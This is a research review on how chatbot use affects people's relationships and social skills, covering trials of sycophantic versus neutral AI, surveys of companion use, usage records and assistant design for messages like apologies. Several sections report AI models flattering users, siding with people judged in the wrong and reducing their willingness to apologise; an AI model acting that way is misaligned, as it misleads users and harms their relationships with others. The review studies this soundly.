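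In one study, people rated how much they would value four kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. In another, people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and rated the support they received. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Valued more from people than from AI | Rated higher for sycophantic than neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
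| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The sycophantic AI was therefore better at providing what people mainly want from friends and family, but no better at giving useful information.

Another 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18, or 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26).

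Feeling that one has talked enough can be harmless, since not every worry needs a second listener, but it is more concerning if the chatbot simply agreed with everything. Participants only predicted what the conversation with their friend or relative would be like, so Ibrahim and colleagues did not find out whether it took more effort or whether it happened.

### Three weeks of advice

In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because automatic agreement could do the most harm there.

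Over the three weeks, people using the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people using the neutral AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. Participants generally preferred to take personal questions to friends and family rather than to AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group.

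Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because participants began comparing other people with the AI. Participants in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation fits the theory that chatbots change what people expect of each other. However, the researchers did not assign the gap at random, and people unhappy with their friends for another reason might also feel less understood by them.

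Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, though the researchers had preregistered it. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic AI did not significantly change how well participants felt others understood them, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

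Participants felt less understood by the challenging AI than by the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful, and were less inclined to follow its advice. But the two AIs did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being over the three weeks.

The main paper gives satisfaction ratings only for the sycophantic and neutral groups. The researchers tracked satisfaction and time with others every week, but the no-AI group filled in surveys only at the beginning and end. The result therefore concerns flattery rather than chatbots in general, and it doesn't show how satisfied people who talked to the neutral AI were compared with people who talked to no AI.

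### How large the differences are

An effect of 0.18 standard deviations is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic AI would expect to need more effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 0.19-point difference in satisfaction is equivalent to about one person in five choosing a rating one point lower while everyone else's rating stayed the same. Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives.

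A friend would probably not notice a change this small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. Three weeks is too short to show whether the dissatisfaction would grow, level off or fade as the novelty wore off.

People may also seek out the kind of AI that has these effects. In the last of the five studies, 500 people briefly tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's style is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent these effects.

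### Willingness to apologise

A sycophantic AI could do more direct damage by persuading people that they have nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. Some of the cases were 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and others of its time, so the rate may be different for current systems.

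The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

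| Experiment | Belief in being right, after endorsement | Willingness to repair the conflict, after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the AI's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply from "AI" or "a person" | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received endorsement with people who received criticism. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people already knew the other person and had presumably partly made up their minds. Even there, willingness to make amends was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written it.

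Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

None of the experiments had a neutral comparison group, so the differences could come from flattery making people less willing to apologise, from criticism making them more willing, or from both. Suppose, for example, that people who consulted no AI would rate their willingness at 4.5. If criticism raised it to 4.9 and flattery lowered it to 4.4, flattery would account for only 0.1 of the 0.5-point difference.

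Ibrahim and colleagues made the missing comparison but measured different outcomes. They thought people might have become less satisfied with their social lives because the AI had taken their side against friends and relatives. In an additional study, 1,099 people talked once with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI about a conflict. Those who talked with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more and were no worse at considering that person's perspective. If the two groups were equal in size, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, so it probably would have detected any effect much larger than those in the main studies.

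The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can feel more justified and less inclined to apologise without thinking any worse of the other side. The neutral AI may also have had some of the same effect as the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. For example, if someone describes keeping a friend waiting for an hour and the AI lists several ways of looking at it, they may conclude that they did nothing very wrong.

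When someone owes an apology, criticism from an AI leads to more apologies than endorsement does. The evidence that flattery is worse than neutral advice or no advice is much weaker.

### Choosing a person or an AI

People may get less practice at confiding in each other if they choose to talk to an AI instead. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three studies. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose to discuss it with either an AI or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. They tended to expect a human stranger to be more supportive than an AI, but also more judgemental.

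In two of the three studies, the researchers then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person an AI or a human listener for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew whether their listener was an AI or a human. Both kinds of listener were told to be supportive and empathetic. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people with a human listener did. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI mostly rated it about the same as a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's replies to the two groups as equally empathetic, so the difference in ratings seems to come from what people had wanted. Shi and colleagues argue that AI's frequent advantage over people in giving emotional support is largely limited to those who prefer AI.

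The human listeners were untrained strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. A close friend might have done better than either, and could have asked about the other people in the story by name.

Afterwards, 70.1% of participants who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. Readers can also use the study's group sizes to calculate what the same people had chosen beforehand.

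| Assigned listener | Chose AI before the conversation | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap comes from the people who talked to a human stranger, whose overall preference for AI fell by 17 percentage points after five minutes of conversation. It hardly changed among those who spent the five minutes with an AI. The comparison is slightly rough because the human option was called "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the later one.

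The results are more encouraging than the paper's emphasis suggests. Participants found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. Fear of judgement seems to be one of the main reasons people confide in a machine, and a single conversation with a person reduced it. Someone who avoids such conversations never finds this out. However, participants who had wanted a human listener received less emotional support from the stranger than they had hoped.

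### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with 981 participants. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other results from the same trial, so the two papers count as a single piece of evidence.

Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text or one of two kinds of voice. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues, and they could tick both AI and human options.

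| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Talking with ChatGPT about personal matters made people more willing to discuss them with an AI and less willing to discuss them with a person. Conversations about other topics had almost no effect, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone does not explain the shift. Nearly three quarters of people in the personal group would still choose a person.

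This comparison calls for caution because the personal group was already keener on AI than the non-personal group at the start. The gap was 11 percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The final analysis includes 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group, leaving those whom the conversations were most likely to win over. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but this cannot fully correct for differences in who dropped out.

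The shift in preference was stronger among people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings. This is consistent with the results on sycophantic AI, but it is only a correlation. People who were growing fond of the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings, which gave it more to validate.

Fang and colleagues found that neither the assigned topic nor the use of text or voice had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising with real people. Participants were less lonely on average after the month than before it, but everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused the improvement. People who voluntarily spent more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

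That last result cannot show that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may use chatbots more. A year-long study described by PsyPost suggests the influence could run both ways. People who felt more emotionally isolated than others tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use was followed by more isolation. Repeated surveys help establish which came first, and the researchers also recorded events such as break-ups and house moves. They could still have missed another cause of both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a gradual worsening of mood.

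In the 28-day trial, personal conversations changed whom people said they would confide in, but the researchers detected no change in how much participants socialised. Sycophantic AI also changed how satisfied people were with their social lives, but not how much time they spent with others. Attitudes may change before behaviour does, or people may say they would confide in an AI but still confide in friends or family.

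### Comparisons with human contact

The 28-day trial could not show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than talking to a person, or to nobody. A smaller trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared all three more directly. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

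Texting a fellow student may have helped partly because, unlike texting a chatbot, it could lead to a new acquaintance. Two new students can compare timetables, complain about the same lecturer and eventually meet for coffee. The students who texted each other also spent two weeks practising how to keep up a conversation with someone who might be busy, shy or dull. The reported results concern loneliness, though, so it is only a guess that this practice improved their conversational skill.

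Giving up AI seems to have a small effect in the same direction. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one group went without AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after they started using AI again, they were still slightly less lonely than the comparison group. The difference may have lasted because they kept up some of the contacts they had renewed during the break. These participants mainly used AI for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of confiding in a chatbot.

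### Behaviour towards other people

None of these studies tested interpersonal skill, so they cannot show whether weeks of chatbot conversations improve or weaken it. Someone can be dissatisfied with their friends and prefer to confide in a chatbot, yet still handle a quarrel well. In an article from Stanford (2026), Myra Cheng worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that if people talk to each other less often or less deeply, they may become worse at seeing another person's perspective. Both predictions are reasonable, but their experiments did not test them.

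The letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to a behavioural test, but people wrote them soon after an AI had told them they were right or wrong. A letter without an apology may show only that the writer saw no need for one. The same person might have apologised well if they had thought they owed one.

To find out whether friends notice a change that laboratory tasks would miss, researchers could add participants' friends and relatives to a trial like the three-week one. At the end, each participant would discuss a real disagreement with a friend or relative, with no AI present. The friend or relative would then rate how well the participant had listened, without being told which AI, if any, the participant had been using. The researchers could also let some participants decide when to raise the disagreement, and count how many did. If those who had used the sycophantic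 AI listened well but rarely raised the subject, they would have lost the willingness to have the conversation but not the ability.

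## Interviews, surveys and records of everyday use

Surveys, interviews and companies' records cover how people use AI in everyday life, whereas in a trial researchers decide who talks to an AI and about what. They are weak evidence about skill, but they help show whether the trials test uses that matter, and they suggest effects that nobody has tested yet.

### How common each use is

The best figures for adults come from two large American surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February used chatbots. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened about 4,000 internet users in May and questioned 1,000 "companion users", a group that made up 27% of adults online.

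The label "companion user" is broader than it sounds. People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, the most common being entertainment. Looking at each purpose separately is more informative. For example, 38% of companion users had asked for advice on personal matters. Since companion users made up 27% of adults online, that is about 10% of all adults online. The table gives the other shares on the same basis.

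| Use | Share of US adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on personal matters, such as relationships | 10% of those online | Rainie and Husser |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 5% of those online | Rainie and Husser |
| Company when lonely | 5% of those online | Rainie and Husser |
| Companionship | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |
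| Romantic chat | 2% of those online | Rainie and Husser |

Rehearsal seems to be about half as common as asking for advice. Neither survey lists drafting personal messages as a use, although most experiments on trust concern it. Zhu and Molnar did ask about messages but counted editing and writing together.

Some people have AI write their personal messages. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes a "confession box" that the artist Olivia Tai set up in San Francisco for people's AI secrets. One person admitted that AI had written their break-up text, and another that ChatGPT had written every text to their boyfriend. People with such secrets were more likely to leave notes, so the notes can't show how common this is.

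The wording of a question can change the answer. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which covers the same survey as Rainie and Husser's report, found that 53% of companion users agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. This is well above the 38% who reported asking for personal advice in the past six months, perhaps because agreeing with a general statement is easier than recalling a particular occasion.

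Estimates of how many young adults use AI for romance differ even more. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Rainie and Husser's figures imply that about 4% of adults under 30 who are online had used AI for romantic chat. The surveys probably recruited different kinds of people or asked about different things. Neither figure is reliable until someone explains the gap.

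### Company records

Companies can count conversations without relying on users' memories. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used an automated tool to sort about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026, after filtering for unique users. In about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives, and 12% of those conversations concerned relationships, or 0.7% of the total.

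This is compatible with the surveys. Someone who asks about a quarrel once a month and about work every day counts as an advice-seeker in a survey, but would most likely appear in Anthropic's sample asking about work. The tool also searched for people asking what to do, so it may have missed many who wanted an apology written. Claude's users aren't typical either, since only 13% of Rainie and Husser's companion users had used it.

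BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship* reports an earlier Anthropic study, in which 2.9% of conversations were for emotional support or personal advice and under 0.5% were for companionship or role play. The later figure of 6% also includes questions about money, careers and health, so the rise from 2.9% isn't evidence of growth.

The kind of flattery tested in the trials also occurs in everyday use. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

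In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. The lost-practice theory depends on whom people would have asked instead of Claude, and Anthropic notes that it can't determine this.

### Teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, asked teenagers about AI companions, including general chatbots used as companions. The Post Millennial reports that 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, and 18% for "conversation or social practice". It describes the 18% as a share of the 33%, but the uses it lists add up to only 59%, so the percentages for individual uses are almost certainly shares of all the teenagers.

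The 18% figure probably overestimates rehearsal, since the item also covers teenagers who were just chatting. It also does not show whether those who practised then found it easier to talk to a classmate. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% of American teenagers used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The figure for support is higher among adults under 30, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

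### What people expect AI to do to relationships

Young adults use chatbots for support more than older people do, but many of them think it does harm. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a June 2026 survey of 3,488 Americans. In it, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. Pew Research Center reports that 49% of adults under 30 say chatbots hurt such people.

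People see much less effect in their own lives. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users about their relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots helped, 15% said they hurt, and 72% said they did neither. 61% said chatbots helped their productivity. People may notice harm in others more readily than in themselves. The questions also differ, because most users don't turn to a chatbot out of loneliness.

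The 72% figure doesn't rule out small effects, such as the difference in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, because nobody could notice a change that small in their own feelings and trace it to a chatbot.

Companion users also tend to prefer talking with people. In the Elon survey, 59% would rather talk with friends and family, 11% would rather talk with AI, and 27% valued both about equally. A majority still expected AI to increase isolation and loneliness in society.

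### Young adults who ask for advice

In the summer of 2025, Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of whom were Chinese. In close relationships, they generally disliked having AI write their words and used it for advice instead. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships, but most of them still wanted to keep using AI, for example because it calmed them down.

The other interviewees thought AI had helped. One, whom the paper calls Coco, lost all her money in a scam and felt blamed by her parents' reaction. The AI suggested that they were worried. She then explained her feelings to them, and has since told them more about her life. Another, Maggie, noticed that the AI's replies began with empathy, then explained why it understood her, and then made suggestions. She now begins with empathy when she talks to people.

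Those who found AI helpful also tended to use it less over time. Jimmy, who had asked it how to approach the woman who became his girlfriend, said he had learned from its advice and could now handle similar situations on his own. Wan and Hwang suggest that AI advice may work like scaffolding, which people need only until they have built the skill. If so, a company could be wrong to treat falling use as a failure, because it may mean that users have learned what they needed.

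Use might fall for other reasons. Some interviewees cut back because they feared becoming dependent. Jimmy may also have had fewer hints to decode once he and his girlfriend were a couple. It would therefore be better to track consultations with the AI per disagreement than total consultations.

It is also uncertain whether these people had become better at communicating. Wan and Hwang recruited them through social media posts seeking people who had asked AI for such advice, and those who had tried it once and found it useless were probably less likely to reply. The study had no comparison group, and people in their early twenties usually learn a lot about relationships with or without a chatbot. The interviewees also had to judge their progress from memory, and someone who believes AI taught them to communicate may remember being clumsier than they were.

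The interviewers asked whether people felt more capable, but confidence can rise without an improvement in skill, as it did in the CARE trial. Coco said she sounded like a good communicator when she used AI, and wondered whether she would still be one if she stopped using it.

Researchers could answer her question with an experiment that randomly gives some people access to AI advice for three months and others none. Everyone would keep a record of their disagreements, and at the end each person would settle one without AI. If the scaffolding theory is right, people with access will consult the AI in a smaller share of their disagreements as the months pass, and will then do better unaided than the comparison group. If that share fell but the two groups did equally well, people might have lost interest in the AI or become more sure of themselves.

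Interviews are better at showing how people interpret what others do. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees saw someone's use of AI to communicate with them as a sign of effort. One nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. In experiments on senders' reputations, people usually think less of senders who use AI. The findings may differ because many of those experiments concern wording that AI supplied, or because these interviewees all used AI themselves. To test these explanations, researchers could show AI users and non-users the same apology and vary whether they say the sender wrote it alone, asked AI for advice first, or had AI draft it.

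### Authentic feeling and authentic phrasing

*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. Many users said they knew what they felt and only needed help with the wording. One compared using AI to picking out a greeting card. Wang and Luppi use the term "articulation labor" for the work of putting a feeling into words a partner can receive, and argue that people can hand this work to AI while the feeling remains their own.

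Recipients often rejected the distinction. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. Another was annoyed at first but decided that her husband's use of ChatGPT meant he cared, and it led to difficult conversations they needed to have.

Negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones. But the researchers found the posts by searching for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and people seldom post about a message that was well received. The posts therefore show what the two sides argue about, but not how partners usually react.

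Some users worked out what they felt as they put it into words. One couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until they began typing to ChatGPT and it replied with a question. This user resembles the "reflective engagers" whom Lai and Archer approve of, but the AI's words may also have shaped the feeling that the user then called their own.

Wang and Luppi predict that if people mainly want help with wording, they will turn to AI more when a message is hard to phrase, and less when the feeling is strong but the phrases are familiar. An experiment could test this by asking people to write both an apology for a missed dinner and a note of condolence, with a chatbot available for either, and recording whether they use it for each. If the prediction is right, people will lose the most practice at the messages they already find hardest to phrase.

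### Decoding messages and winning arguments

Many of the users in Wang and Luppi's collection also pasted in a partner's message to ask what it meant. They were handing AI a different part of interpersonal skill, working out how someone feels. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026) describes the same habit and a more combative one. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication studies, says some young people have AI analyse what a friend, partner or parent has said, then present the result as proof that they are right. Accounts from Manning's students suggest that the other person usually makes excuses or rolls their eyes.

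Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist quoted in the same article, has seen people with social anxiety ask someone out because AI helped them write the message. She has also seen people so dependent on AI replies that they feel like strangers in their own relationships. Both outcomes are believable, but we can't tell from a clinician's impressions which is more common.

If two people both use AI to write and interpret their messages, they may learn very little about each other. *'It's just his AI and my AI going back and forth'* (Munis, 2026) describes an employee who suspected that AI had written a confusing message from her boss. She asked her own AI what it meant, and it offered to draft a reply. She realised that the two AIs were in effect having the conversation, and complained that she couldn't work out how to deal with her boss. The story comes second-hand from an executive at Skillsoft, which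 sells a tool for practising conversations, so it is only an illustration.

It does suggest an experiment that differs from those on smart replies. Pairs of strangers could work together by text for several weeks, with AI help for both, one or neither. Researchers would then remove the AI and ask each person to predict what the other would object to in a new plan. Pairs in which both people had used AI might like each other as much as other pairs do but predict less accurately.

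### Romantic relationships with AI

The clearest reports of social withdrawal come from people with an AI partner. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 such people, mostly young women from a community on the Chinese social platform Rednote. Ten of them also had a human partner.

The harm participants reported most widely was less desire for human contact, which the paper attributes to eight of them. One said that when they saw beautiful scenery or ate something delicious, they wanted to send a picture to the AI before showing friends or family. Others described benefits that carried over to their dealings with people. A woman who had left a violent partner said that talking through her frustrations with the AI had taught her to stay calm when customers or colleagues complained at work, and another participant's relationship with her human partner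 improved.

Pang and colleagues explain these opposite outcomes by arguing that AI amplifies whatever state the user is already in. But an explanation made afterwards can fit any result, since one can always say that people who withdrew were already inclined to avoid others and people who improved were ready to grow. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure how much people avoid closeness before they first use a companion, then randomly assign them to use one or to keep a diary. If Pang and colleagues are right, the companion should make avoidant people withdraw further and help the others. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI didn't support the related idea that effects are concentrated among people with weak social ties.

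Participants needed a current AI relationship and at least ten public posts or comments about it, so the sample also leaves out people who had tried one and gone back to human company, whose experience may have been different.

Even so, people's reports of wanting less company deserve more weight than their reports of communicating better. People can tell when they no longer feel like calling a friend, and this change fits the measured shift towards confiding in AI after a month of personal conversations. It is harder for them to tell that they have become worse listeners. Their friends and partners are best placed to notice, but Pang and colleagues did not interview them. One participant said her friends had noticed that she had become calculating and was easily upset by disagreement. Her therapist, who had first suggested chatting with AI, later advised her not to rely on it too much.

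## Designing assistants that leave people more capable

When someone asks a chatbot for help apologizing to a friend, it can write the apology, ask what the person wants to say, comment on their draft, or play the friend so they can practice. Designers choose the default. A few recent studies have compared forms of help, but they mostly measured how people felt about a text they had just written, so they are better evidence about whether people feel the text is their own than about whether their skills improve.

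### Questions compared with suggested wording

Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing about gratitude. Some wrote a letter to someone and others wrote a private reflection. The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o. "Co-writing" suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for about a second. When someone began a letter to "Baba", it offered "thank you for always being there for me", which the writer could accept by pressing a key. "Scaffolding" showed an open question after 20 seconds without typing, such as how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby, but added no words to the text.

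People who got questions claimed more ownership on a slider from "AI" to "me". The kind of help explained only about 2% of the variation in these ratings, and a separate ownership questionnaire showed no difference. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much control they felt, who they thought had led the writing, how well the text matched what they meant, or how confident they were about writing. Among the letter writers, whose task was closest to an apology, the slider ratings did not differ significantly either.

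Questions didn't lead people to reveal more about themselves either. A language model rated each text from 1 to 3 for feelings, thoughts and personal information, and the averages were nearly identical. Letters scored above 2.8 for feelings with both kinds of help, so neither could have done much better.

The two groups may have had more similar experiences than the researchers intended. Letter writers in the co-writing group accepted only 12% of the AI's suggestions on average, so they wrote most of the text themselves. In the scaffolding group, 16% of those who gave comments said the help was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared. People who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership of their letters (a correlation of −0.43), but caring less about the letter might explain both. Everyone had some AI help and nobody wrote a second letter without it, so the study can't show whether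 either kind of help improved or weakened people's own writing.

### Who writes first

Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, studied the order in which the person and the AI contribute. Fifteen people used a tool built into an imitation of Reddit to answer real posts from online mental health communities. One button generated a complete reply. Another proposed changes to the user's draft, which the user could accept or ignore one at a time.

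Participants who wrote first and revised afterwards tended to describe the process as collaboration. Two others felt they were cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write a draft for the AI to tidy. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants' sense of ownership depended on who began and directed the writing. They are inconsistent about whether the amount of AI text also mattered, and 15 interviews can't settle it, because people who start from a generated reply usually also end up with more of the AI's words. An experiment could separate the two by holding the AI's share of the final text constant and varying only who wrote first.

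A larger trial gives weaker support for the idea that writing first is enough. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) recruited 550 social media users to answer vaccine-sceptical posts. Participants wrote alone, with an open-ended chatbot or with a tool offering preset kinds of help, or they drafted a comment that AI then rewrote. They rated their own comments from 1 to 7.

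| Help | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Open-ended chatbot | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Preset kinds of help | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| AI rewriting of own draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

People who drafted first lost as much of their own tone as anyone else. Only the chatbot group felt that their comments reflected their real thoughts significantly less than the unaided group did. The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another, however, so this result doesn't show that the other two tools were better. The AI groups thought their comments were more effective but were no more willing to post them.

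Advice that leaves all the wording to users may preserve more of their skill. Wan and Hwang report that Meng and colleagues (2025) found that people seeking to support others considered AI guidance more helpful and authentic than text that AI had written or modified, because they kept their own voice. They also cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024), in which people who had AI write or change their messages seemed to be making less effort. Satisfaction with the relationship did not differ significantly between advice from an AI and advice from a human. These are again opinions about help and relationships, so they don't show that people who received guidance later managed better alone.

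### One apology, four kinds of help

Suppose Tom misses dinner with his friend Ruth for the second time, and she waits an hour for him. He tells a chatbot what happened, explains that he stayed late at work, and asks it to write an apology.

The chatbot could write the full message: "Ruth, I'm so sorry about last night. You waited an hour for me and you deserved better. Let me take you out this weekend to make it up to you." Tom then practises little beyond reading it and deciding whether it's good enough. He hasn't had to think about what that hour was like for Ruth, and the chatbot has made a promise for him about the weekend. He might still learn something from a good example, as people did in the cover letter experiments, but probably not much if he sends it after a glance.

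The chatbot could instead ask Tom what he thinks bothered Ruth most. He says it was probably that this was the second time. The chatbot then asks whether there is anything he wants her to know that isn't an excuse. His answer is already most of an apology, in his own words: "She'd had a horrible month and I knew that, and I still let dinner be the thing that slipped."

Tom has practised working out how Ruth feels and saying it, but the chatbot supplied the questions, so he hasn't practised knowing what to ask himself. The evidence for this kind of help is thin. In the gratitude study, 12% of people who got questions mentioned that the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got suggested wording. Asking for hints also seemed to protect people's learning in one of the fractions experiments, though people chose for themselves whether to use the AI that way.

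Tom could write a draft first and get feedback from the chatbot. He writes, "Sorry about last night!! Work was crazy and my phone died. You know what I'm like." The chatbot points out that everything after the first sentence is about Tom, and that in the last line he asks Ruth to put up with it, but it leaves the rewriting to him. He tries again: "I'm sorry I left you sitting there for an hour. I knew by six that I'd be late and I should have rung."

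Here Tom does all the writing, but he doesn't have to spot the problem himself and could come to rely on someone else to do it. The best evidence for feedback comes from the trials with simulated partners, though none of them tested how people communicated with their friends. The interviews about PeerPen suggest that feedback should also include reasons. The tool showed people what it would change but not why the change would be more supportive, so they had to guess the principle. If Tom knows the reason for a correction, he can apply it to an apology to his sister next month, not just to what he writes to Ruth.

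If Tom plans to phone Ruth, he can rehearse with the chatbot playing her. He apologizes and says work ran late. "You said that in March," the chatbot replies as Ruth. Tom starts to explain about the deadline, then stops and says she's right.

Rehearsing with a simulated Ruth lets Tom practice answering an angry person without defending himself, which he can't prepare on paper. The AI does almost none of that work for him. But the simulation's only information about March comes from Tom, and if his account was unfair to Ruth, he is practicing with an inaccurate version of her. Rehearsal is the only approach with evidence that the skill transfers to conversations with real people, though that evidence comes from small trials. It also takes longer than most people will spend on a text message.

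Tom could combine these forms of help by sending the chatbot a rough line, getting a comment on it, and seeing a full draft only after his second attempt. One participant in the PeerPen study preferred roughly this order, writing a reply first and then using the tool to strengthen it. Starting with his own attempt would give Tom something to compare to the AI's version.

### When a full draft is the right help

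Many messages don't need this much attention. Someone moving a dental appointment has nothing to learn from writing the request. If Tom is stuck on a train while Ruth waits at the restaurant, a smart reply that says "Running late, there by 8" is more useful to her than a thoughtful message sent later.

Spelling and sentence structure may be the main obstacle for a person with dyslexia, and Ruth doesn't care about either. They could say aloud what they want to tell her and have AI turn it into clean text. The AI would do much of the writing, but the person would still have worked out what went wrong and what to say about it.

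Someone apologising in a second language could write the message in their first language and have AI translate it. They could then ask for a literal translation back, to check that the message hasn't become more formal or more affectionate than they intended. They might also ask whether an explanation sounds polite in the other language or like an excuse, since even a very considerate person may need advice about custom.

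The studies of writing tools offer little guidance on people who are less fluent in English. Bui and colleagues recruited only people fluent in English, and all 15 of Kim and colleagues' participants spoke it as their first language. If designers relied on results like these to require users to write first, the rule would be hardest on people who struggle to write without help.

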